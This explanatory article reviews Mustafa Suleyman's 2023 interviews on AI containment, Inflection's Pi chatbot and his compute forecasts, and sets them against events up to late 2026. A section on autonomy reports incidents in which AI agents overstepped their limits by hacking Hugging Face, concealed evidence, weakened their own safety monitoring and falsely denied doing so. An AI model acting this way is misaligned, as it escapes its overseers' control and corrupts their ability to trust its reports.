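# Mustafa Suleyman in 2023 on containment and near-term AI capabilities

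## Suleyman, Inflection AI and the 2023 interviews

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, Microsoft AI. In September 2023 he was chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI and was promoting *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. The book argues for containment, Suleyman's word for society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary stop a technology as it spreads. In podcast interviews around its publication, he forecast AI models a thousand times larger within three years and opposed giving away future versions of the most capable models.

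The fullest record of his views that autumn is an interview with Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It was released on September 1, 2023 and lasts 59 minutes, according to Podcast Addict's *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023). Wiblin asked him listeners' questions, several of them sceptical, which makes the interview more useful than friendlier ones from the same year, such as the Masters of Scale interview with Reid Hoffman, his Inflection co-founder. The Dwarkesh Podcast's archive has no Suleyman episode for 2023, though people sometimes place the Wiblin interview there. The DeepMind founder on that show in autumn 2023 was Shane Legg.

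Before working in AI, Suleyman left a philosophy degree at Oxford after two years to help start a telephone counselling service for young British Muslims, then worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and cofounded a conflict-resolution firm. He described those years in May 2023 in *Will Everyone Have a Personal AI?*, an episode of the podcast No Priors. He had facilitated one part of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, where 192 countries failed to agree, and came away thinking that the world's systems of government would not keep up with technology.

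He founded DeepMind the next year with Legg and Demis Hassabis. Their business plan promised to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "ethically and safely". AGI means AI that can do a very wide range of tasks well. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman ran its applied work until 2019. He told Wiblin that he spent much of that decade trying, with little success, to give outsiders a way to check what DeepMind was doing. The founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Later they tried to spin DeepMind out as a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Google also appointed a nine-person outside ethics board, which collapsed within a week after campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then became reluctant to go ahead with the spin-out as well.

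From 2020 Suleyman worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that predated ChatGPT. He pushed the company to launch it, but Google declined. He left in January 2022, partly because of that decision, and founded Inflection that March with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher.

### How developers train and release models

Much of what Suleyman said in 2023 depends on a few technical terms. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples to shape how it behaves. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds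 they rate highly. Much of fine-tuning is meant to improve alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. When Suleyman called one model "larger" than another in these interviews, he generally meant that it used more training compute, not that it had more weights. Developers train models on graphics chips, and in 2023 every laboratory wanted Nvidia's H100. Capability depends on more than compute, because developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute. Suleyman's example on No Priors was DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found that a smaller model could roughly match bigger ones if it trained for longer on more data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, regardless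 of how its developer achieved that capability.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a spectrum from closed to open release of AI models in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). At the closed end, a developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software can send prompts and receive answers. At the open end, which Suleyman calls "open source", the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the model. A developer can switch off an API, but nobody can recall weights once they are public.

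### Pi as a safety choice

Investors had put over a billion dollars into Inflection. Suleyman told Wiblin that it had about 40 staff and 6,000 H100s in operation, and would have 22,000 H100s by December 2023. He also said it was installing 1,000 to 2,000 a month. At that rate it would have had at most 14,000 by December, so either a large delivery was due or he misspoke. He described the company's purpose modestly, given how much hardware it had: "we're not an AGI company; we're not trying to build a superintelligence" (an AI far more capable than people).

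Inflection AI launched Pi, short for "personal intelligence", as a free chatbot in May 2023. Suleyman thought rival chatbots behaved like talking encyclopedias. Pi was meant to be a companion that was patient, curious about the user and willing to back down when wrong. It declined romantic conversation. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch that it also advised people to seek professional help if they seemed to be in danger. Suleyman expected to charge a subscription eventually, because he thought a company funded by its users' fees has less incentive to sell their data or attention.

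Suleyman presented several of Pi's limits as safety measures. Pi did not write code, and outside developers could not build on it because Inflection offered no API. The company fine-tuned it "very aggressively", with a great deal of RLHF. Inflection also did no work on the two capabilities that worried him most, autonomy and recursive self-improvement. By autonomy he meant systems that set their own goals and act without human oversight. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds its successors, and each version speeds up the next.

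He said the result was a chatbot that "isn't susceptible to any of the jailbreaks or prompt hacks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore the limits its developers trained into it. He offered little evidence for this very strong claim beyond an invitation to send him counterexamples on Twitter. He acknowledged that Inflection had published nothing on its alignment work. Pi also had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so presumably far fewer people were trying to break it.

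The fine-tuning also sometimes failed in ordinary use, without a clever prompt. In one harmless case in March 2024, a reporter asked Pi whether there was any ability it wished it had, and Pi answered that it sometimes wished it could experience emotions. Suleyman responded, in Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024), that a chatbot should not talk about its wishes and "we should rein that in".

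The argument from narrowness seems better to me​dium-term scrutiny than the jailbreak claim does.

Narrowness is the sounder half of Suleyman's case, because a chatbot that writes no code and that outsiders cannot build on is less useful to a criminal, even if a jailbreak works. But the narrowness was more in the product than in the underlying model, and Inflection could remove it at any time. *Inflection-2* (2023), Inflection AI's announcement of its next model, reported that the model did well on code and mathematics although neither had been an explicit focus of training, and that fine-tuning could improve its coding further.

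Suleyman's line on autonomy was also blurry. On No Priors he said he did not want AIs that "wander off doing their own thing", but he also looked forward to Pi buying groceries, booking holidays and negotiating with other AIs. An assistant that spends money and works in the background needs many of the same capabilities as an AI that chooses its own goals, though he could fairly answer that running errands for its owner is not choosing its own goals.

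### What became of Pi

Inflection finished training Inflection-2 in November 2023, using 5,000 H100s and about 10^25 FLOP, and called it the second most capable language model in the world. Its successor followed on March 7, 2024. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports that the new model reached 94% of the average performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, with 40% of the training compute. The first Inflection model had reached about 72% of GPT-4's performance with about 4% of the compute. Some of the largest gains were in mathematics and coding, and the company listed coding among the things people now did with Pi, so the first of the 2023 limits had lasted about six months after the Wiblin interview.

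Pi then had one million daily and six million monthly users, when OpenAI's most recent figure for ChatGPT was 100 million a week. Suleyman told Axios that Pi's user base had been growing by around 10% a week for two months, a rate that would have more than doubled it. The CMA, however, ranked Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, and found that those visits hardly grew between January and April. Microsoft objected that web visits exclude people who use phone apps, so the web data does not refute Suleyman's claim outright. But the CMA had also gathered monthly user counts, and it concluded from both measures that Pi was not growing relative to its rivals.

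Suleyman left for Microsoft twelve days after the Inflection-2.5 announcement. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), told employees that Suleyman would head a new organisation, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist, and that "several members" of the Inflection team would join them. The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired almost all of the team. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology and for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. It told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, and that subscriptions from so small a user base were unlikely to pay for developing new models.

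Suleyman told Wiblin that Pi could make Inflection "extremely successful" without any work on autonomy or self-improvement. That bet failed, though probably not because of Inflection's restraint.

 The CMA's explanation was more ordinary: competitors could readily copy the features that set Pi apart if customers came to value them.

After the departures, Inflection AI turned to selling AI to businesses. It withdrew Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger in May 2024, Neowin reported. In August, its new chief executive, White, announced a cap on messages for free users in *The Future of Pi*. According to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), the company had until very recently considered phasing out the consumer version. Inflection AI also lifted its bar on outside developers and now has terms of service for access to Pi's model through an API.

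Pi was still available in July 2026, free on the web and on phones, with a recently redesigned app and no paid tier, according to Chorus, a competing vendor. Few people seem to use it. AppGoblin's *Pi, your personal AI* puts the iPhone app at roughly 5,800 monthly users in 2026. That is a rough outside estimate that excludes the website and Android, but it would have to be off by an enormous amount for the total to be near six million.

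In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft AI, taking up the goal he had disclaimed. By June 2026 he was saying that superintelligence was close (Llopart, 2026, *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca*), and in December he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). This does not strictly contradict his 2023 remark, which described one company's product, and he never promised to stay away from superintelligence for good. But he had presented that product choice to Wiblin as a sign of restraint, and it did not outlast his time at the company. He also told Wiblin that he would step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement when the need arose, but did not say how he would recognise that moment.

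## Containment: the argument and the objections to it

Suleyman (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, an excerpt from the book, defines containment as an "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", from the first research to everyday use. Containment is a society's ability to control a technology as a whole, whereas alignment concerns how one AI system behaves. A society can have either without the other. For example, a well-aligned model could still spread to people who retrain it to do harm, while if a developer could reliably switch off a badly aligned model, it might do little damage.

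Computer scientists also use "containment" for confining a single AI system, for instance on a machine with no internet access. Suleyman meant something broader, and wrote in his Foreign Affairs essay *Containment for AI* (2024) that he did not want to put AI in a sealed box, except in cases such as rogue AI malware. He took the word from George Kennan, the American diplomat who argued for containing the Soviet Union, and told Axios in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that keeping human control of AI would take the same kind of long-range plan. The analogy is imperfect because, as a newspaper review reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project points out, communism was forced on people, whereas we adopt AI willingly for what it promises.

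The book ends with ten steps, which Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI’s Wave*, a critical review from 2024, go through in order:

1. An "Apollo program" for research on AI safety and biosafety.
2. Audits to check that safety measures work.
3. Choke points, such as export controls, to buy time.
4. Critics who build the technology themselves.
5. Companies with a purpose beyond profit.
6. Governments that build technology and set standards.
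7. International treaties.
8. A culture of caution among developers, including openness about failures.
9. Public movements for containment.
10. Coherence, so that the other steps reinforce each other.

The Publishers Weekly review *The Coming Wave* (2023) highlights two of the more concrete proposals, a "bulletproof off switch" for every AI and government licences for building the most sophisticated systems. Much of the rest is vague. In a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong could only guess what containment meant from the advice on achieving it, and found a single sentence on avoiding recursive self-improvement and autonomy. The complaint is fair, because if containment includes everything from an export ban to a change in engineers' attitudes, it is hard to say what would count as failing at it.

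Both reviews include objections to the Apollo programme. Mitcham and Fuchs think AI safety is less like landing on the moon than like ending poverty, which takes more than money and engineering. The LessWrong review raises the concern that one big project would discourage new approaches while researchers still disagree on how to give an AI its goals.

### The argument for containment

Suleyman argues from history that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that AI will too, giving small groups powers that only states have had. He expects commercial, scientific and geopolitical incentives to keep development going. In his view, unchecked spread could end in catastrophe, but handing control to a few could end in authoritarian rule, so societies have to find a narrow path between the two.

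In his essay, Suleyman points out that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 50 years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in eight years, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki summary of the book, lists attempts to resist the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), none of which worked for long. Mitcham and Fuchs say that professional historians would find the book's wave metaphor simplistic, but don't say where it goes wrong. One problem is that people rarely call a technology "foundational" unless it has spread, so a survey of foundational technologies is bound to find that they spread.

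Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Suleyman calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states that want their own and a long record of accidents and close calls. But the accidents show that the weapons are dangerous, not that they spread. Eighty years after Hiroshima, nine states have them and no private group does, which looks like fairly successful containment. The better reply is that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, so the closest equivalent to uranium in AI is chips.

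Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that social media gave individuals the reach of a newspaper, and that AI that can act in the world would give them the capacity of an organisation or even a state. An obvious objection is that power is relative. Governments and security companies get AI too, usually more of it, so a small group with a new model would face defenders who also have one. Suleyman could answer that attackers have an advantage, since they need to find only one unpatched hospital while defenders have to protect them all. That seems right for engineered pathogens but is less clear for software, where defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. The book doesn't settle the matter, partly because, as the LessWrong reviewer complains, Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure would look like.

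The proposals have most trouble keeping to the narrow path. Suleyman told Wiblin that centralised power was "equally bad", but several of his tools centralise it. Licences favour companies that can afford to comply, and export controls help the countries that are already ahead. In his essay he suggests counterweights, including critics on companies' staff and guaranteed access to advanced systems, but he gives them only a clause each.

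Suleyman admits in the book that "there is no functional 'we'" to carry out containment, and he proposes building one. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent a dangerous project elsewhere, and they doubt that American or European leadership would be enough to set global rules. But they allow that recent European and American legislation looks like an attempt at the steps on governments and treaties.

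Suleyman reaches containment largely by elimination. *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, in Diplomatic Courier, summarizes his argument as a choice between letting progress run, containing it, and halting it, which is neither feasible nor practical. Yet the book's first chapter is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". Bad alternatives are a good reason to try containment, but they aren't evidence that it will work. Suleyman partly concedes this, writing that the evidence is against him but "temperamentally I remain an optimist". Mitcham and Fuchs wonder whether he suffers from the "pessimism aversion", or reluctance to accept gloomy conclusions, that he diagnoses in others. By 2024 he was calling containment a "first critical step" and not a final answer. That claim is easier to defend, because delaying the worst uses of a technology by a few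 years is worthwhile even if the technology eventually spreads.

### The incentives in 2026

The claim about incentives is the easiest part of the argument to test. According to the LessWrong review, the book names three incentives: profit, nations' need to protect themselves from each other, and prestige. If Suleyman is right, companies that want to slow down should be unable to do so for long.

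In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

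AI executives also proposed wider plans. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards that would limit the rate of unchecked progress. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Amodei also wanted democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with issues such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

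Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join the push for a slower pace, citing liability and competition. Constantin (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs have since made the same argument in a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals. Herrera reports that AI executives have said a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law, but that President Trump called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

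So a company can stop, at least when one of its own models alarms it, and Suleyman's remark to Wiblin that the ecosystem "defaults to production" was a little too fatalistic. But neither pause lasted longer than two weeks, and by early December the wider plans were still proposals. The record fits a weaker version of his premise, in which one company's restraint soon gives way to the incentives. We can't yet know whether a binding agreement would also give way, because the companies haven't made one.

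### Misuse, autonomy and the ten-year horizon

Suleyman distinguished the danger of misuse, in which people do harm with a model, from that of autonomy, in which the model itself acts outside human control. He thought misuse was an immediate problem. He told Wiblin that he saw no evidence of a runaway "intelligence explosion" that would require slowing capabilities down, and that he stood by "a decade timeframe".

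Suleyman's figure of ten years was approximate. He said people were bad at such estimates and that he could only think in blocks: short term, medium term and "very far out", which meant 20 years or more. He placed danger from the model itself in the medium term. He also said he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within the decade, so he was not claiming that the risk was small when he gave a long horizon.

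Autonomy built in by design and recursive self-improvement, the two capabilities Inflection was avoiding, could make the danger arrive sooner. Wiblin pointed out that many people were already trying to build autonomous agents and asked what would hold them back for ten years. Suleyman answered that early versions would not necessarily be an existential threat, only the beginning of a path towards one.

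Suleyman had a tactical reason for stressing misuse. National security officials took it seriously, whereas talk of superintelligence had made people in policy circles dismiss the subject as speculative. "Stop talking about paperclips!" he said, referring to a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make them. When Wiblin pressed him at the end of the interview, he called misalignment "a super critical issue" and said it needed ten times as many researchers.

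Three years later, the signs he had told people to watch for are visible. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

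This evidence doesn't establish a runaway process, which would require each version to speed up the next. Anthropic's 26% measures who leads the work, not how much faster it goes. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to reconcile with treating self-improvement as a medium-term matter.

The evidence on autonomy is worse for Suleyman. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and sometimes tried to hide the evidence, according to a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). In two later cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it.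 OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

In 2023 Suleyman called the idea of a model that gets out of its box and deceives people a distraction and a form of anthropomorphism. The incidents don't show that any model has lasting goals of its own, and his ten-year forecast of when an existential threat might arrive runs until 2033, so it is still unsettled. Later events have counted against his view that nobody needed to think about slowing down for roughly ten years, and he seems to have dropped it. He called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" and said it was time for the laboratories to coordinate to stay in control. He is still wary of putting numbers on the danger. When Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of AI wiping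 out humanity above 10%, Suleyman told Fortune that this was "not really a helpful frame".

### Was Inflection speeding up the race?

Several of Wiblin's listeners saw a tension between the book's call for "buying time, slowing down" and Inflection's work. The company was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and planning training runs 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-4's, which raised the question of whether Suleyman was hastening what he warned about.

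In reply, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the main threat was the proliferation of power rather than the existence of the models, and that a bigger training run for a chatbot was not dangerous in itself. He said the incentives were so strong that "me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed". He also argued that taking part gave him influence. Inflection was one of seven companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and he thought people who cared about safety had to build AI to show that a safe version was possible.

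The argument that abstaining changes nothing has some force, because laboratories were competing for scarce H100s in 2023 and chips that Inflection didn't buy would probably have gone to a rival. But Wiblin had asked about speed, and Suleyman answered about whether the models would exist at all. A new competitor with over a billion dollars can make the models arrive sooner even if they would have been built anyway, and the date is what matters to someone who wants more time. Every laboratory can also give the same excuse, and if they all do, the race continues partly because each expects it to.

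It is also convenient to believe that one company is too small to affect the pace of AI but important enough to shape its rules. Both could be true, since a company may have more influence through talks at the White House than through one training run. The LessWrong review similarly objects that the book's advice for critics to become builders rests on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain.

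Wiblin then raised Anthropic's reported strategy of studying powerful models without being first to train or release them. Suleyman didn't believe that Anthropic was holding back from training at scale. He preferred openness to restraint, although disclosure helps governments see a race without slowing it. Inflection disclosed how many chips it had, and he thought Google DeepMind should declare the training compute of its upcoming model, Gemini.

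### The difficulty of outside oversight

Suleyman's own attempts at outside oversight had gone badly. Google's ethics board had taken two years to set up, and he described its collapse to Wiblin as "a complete travesty". Its members had no legal power to block a technology or to investigate beyond their remit, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. Three members resigned, followed by the one campaigners had objected to. He recalled Google's attitude after that as "Why are we messing around with this?"

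Suleyman blamed the campaigners and concluded that people must learn to sit down with those they deeply disagree with. Wiblin went further, arguing that giving the public a say in AI means giving power to people whose views a laboratory's staff find offensive, and that it won't happen if the staff won't accept that. Another, simpler explanation is that Google could abandon the board because nothing obliged it to have one. The episode is good evidence against relying on voluntary oversight, but weaker evidence that oversight backed by law would fail.

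When asked for a realistic next step, Suleyman said, "I'm really stuck". Academics could examine the models, but many would later take jobs at a competitor and bring the knowledge with them. He leaned towards using professional security testing firms, an idea he had discussed with Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency. These firms have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still state publicly whether a company meets a standard. He also wanted the law to require "scale audits" of how large each company's latest model was.

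The same problem came up again in September 2026, when Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Suleyman told Herrera that laboratories had suggested this for years. They still had to find a neutral third party, define what an evaluator inside a company would do, set a start date and settle the details with regulators.

### From containing a technology to controlling an AI

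Since joining Microsoft, Suleyman has talked less about who gets AI and more about whether humans can control it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that when he announced the company's superintelligence team in November 2025, he said it had to design an AI "subservient to humans". He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". But he was still accelerating, and wanted Microsoft to train frontier models "of all scales" with its own data and compute (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*).

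In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. The draft also says that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment.

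Suleyman treats denying that AI is conscious as a safety measure. In an essay criticising Anthropic for teaching Claude that it may be conscious, he argued that an AI that thinks its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control. He has a complicated commercial interest in this dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, notes that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and that Suleyman wants to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models.

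Almost all of the code is alignment in the ordinary sense, and it does little to address the book's central worry. An AI that always obeys does not prevent misuse unless it also refuses people who would misuse it. His other proposal that month was closer to containment as the book defines it. He told Fortune that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". This extends the audits he had wanted in 2023 from a model's size to its capabilities.

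Suleyman took his firmest position on November 30, when he told Axios, "If we can't align it we should not build it", and said that in that case "we should stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). He had not gone that far with Wiblin, promising only to step back from particular capabilities when necessary. The rule is hard to apply because developers mostly learn whether they can align a model by training and then testing it. Companies would need to agree on what evidence, from smaller models or early in training, would make them stop before they had built the model they were worried about. Suleyman has not said what that evidence would be. In December he told Fortune that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the frontier because of the high cost of being at the very front, Lichtenberg reports. That would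 give Microsoft little time to learn from another company's model if it went wrong first.

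## Forecasts of model size and of what AI could do

In the Wiblin interview for 80,000 Hours, Suleyman forecast that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, or by September 2026. He said that Inflection alone, "with the compute that we have", would be 100 times beyond the 2023 frontier in 18 months, or by about March 2025. He also said that a single training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away, or no earlier than September 2028.

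Suleyman most plausibly used "larger" to mean more training compute, as elsewhere in the interviews. In the same conversation he compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 by "total training FLOPS". He also said that developers were getting GPT-3's abilities from models with about 1% as many weights, so he is unlikely to have been forecasting a thousandfold rise in the number of weights.

Suleyman seems to have reached the figure of 1,000 by simple extrapolation. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), he recalled assuming that the best models would get ten times more compute every year, which would multiply it by 1,000 in three years. *Trends in AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the growth in compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 125-fold over three years.

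### What Inflection's chips could do

The Inflection forecast is easy to check, because Suleyman disclosed the hardware and invited people to work out what it could train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly used, and a good training run gets perhaps 40% of that out of it. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. The 22,000 chips he expected by December 2023 would therefore have given:

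22,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 operations

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and describes the two models' training compute as similar, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP is a fair round number for GPT-4. Inflection's whole cluster could have done about four times that much computation in 100 days. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken it more than seven years.

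No reasonable adjustment closes that gap. Even if all 22,000 chips had run for the full 18 months, with none serving Pi, they would have reached about 20 times GPT-4's training compute. Training at lower numerical precision might have doubled that. A seven-year run wouldn't make sense either, since a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate the longest sensible run.

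Suleyman was probably comparing the planned run with GPT-4, which had been out for half a year. When Wiblin described the run as 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4's, Suleyman didn't correct him. His claim is easier to reconcile with the cluster's capacity if he meant GPT-3.5, which by his account used a fifth of GPT-4's compute. A hundred times GPT-3.5's compute is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly what the cluster could have done in 18 months of uninterrupted work.

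Inflection-2 used about half of GPT-4's compute, and most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft a year before the forecast was due. Nobody else reached the forecast scale in time either. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10^26 operations to train was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

### What the largest runs reached

A thousand times GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^28 operations. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

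| Training run | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 10^25 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 22,000 H100s for 100 days | 7.6 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 5 |
| Grok 4, the largest known | 5 × 10^26 | 25 |
| Suleyman's forecast for Inflection | 2 × 10^27 | 100 |
| Suleyman's three-year forecast | 2 × 10^28 | 1,000 |

So the forecast missed by a factor of about 40, at least among publicly known training runs. Companies now disclose little, and a larger run could be secret, but the best recent disclosure suggests otherwise. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, gives internal figures on the company's training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less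 than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026) drew attention to the figure on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 75 times as many as GPT-4, and expected its pre-training to start only in January 2027.

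One reason for the shortfall is that pre-training ever larger models stopped looking like the best use of chips. Each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, according to the newsletter Transformer. On that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 pre-training operations, but it used fewer than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Suleyman had told Wiblin that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be "enormous". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, and Epoch AI expected it to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up these methods.

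A shortage of chips only partly explains the miss, because Suleyman was closer to right about the hardware companies would own than about how they would use it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By the earlier arithmetic, it could complete a training run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's in a little over a year. That is too long to be practical, but only about twice the six months Suleyman seemed to have in mind.

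### The $10 billion run

Suleyman's cost forecast has held up better. He couldn't see how a company would "squeeze $10 billion worth of training into six months", and thought people who quoted that figure had miscalculated. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. These spread the cost of the hardware over its working life and assign each run its share. By these estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

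The date of the first $10 billion training run depends on how fast costs grow. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year, while its *Data on AI Models* gave 2.4-fold for large models generally. If the most expensive run in mid-2026 cost $500 million, the first $10 billion run would come in late 2028 at the faster rate and in late 2029 at the slower one. The forecast of "five years away, at least" will probably prove correct, perhaps narrowly.

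Suleyman was talking about a single training run, whereas Epoch AI's projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025 covers spending on all research and development compute. Most of that doesn't go on the final run of any one model.

The cost forecast was also hard to reconcile with the thousandfold one. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or about 3.3-fold in three years. At that rate, a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost 300 times as much. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, which is consistent with Poleg's chart, the run would cost $12 billion. Suleyman expected each generation of chips to give two to three times more computation per dollar, but even then the price would fall below $10 billion only if two new generations arrived within three years. One of the two forecasts was likely to fail, and the one that did had received more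 attention.

He has since repeated the bolder forecast. In December 2026, Lichtenberg reports, he said that runs using 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". A run 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10^29 operations. If computation grew fivefold each year, runs would reach that size in a little over four years, in early 2031. No known data centre is nearly big enough. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would need more than ten years for such a run. Suleyman is right that compute has grown by three or four orders of magnitude since 2020, but "baked in" suggests that someone has already committed to another three orders of magnitude.

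### Could efficiency make up the difference?

Developers have also learned to get more from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which compounds to 216-fold over three years. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations is five times GPT-4's compute, and multiplying that by 216 gives 1,080. On this rough inference, a typical Claude model of 2026 is about as capable as a model trained with 2023 methods and 1,000 times GPT-4's compute.

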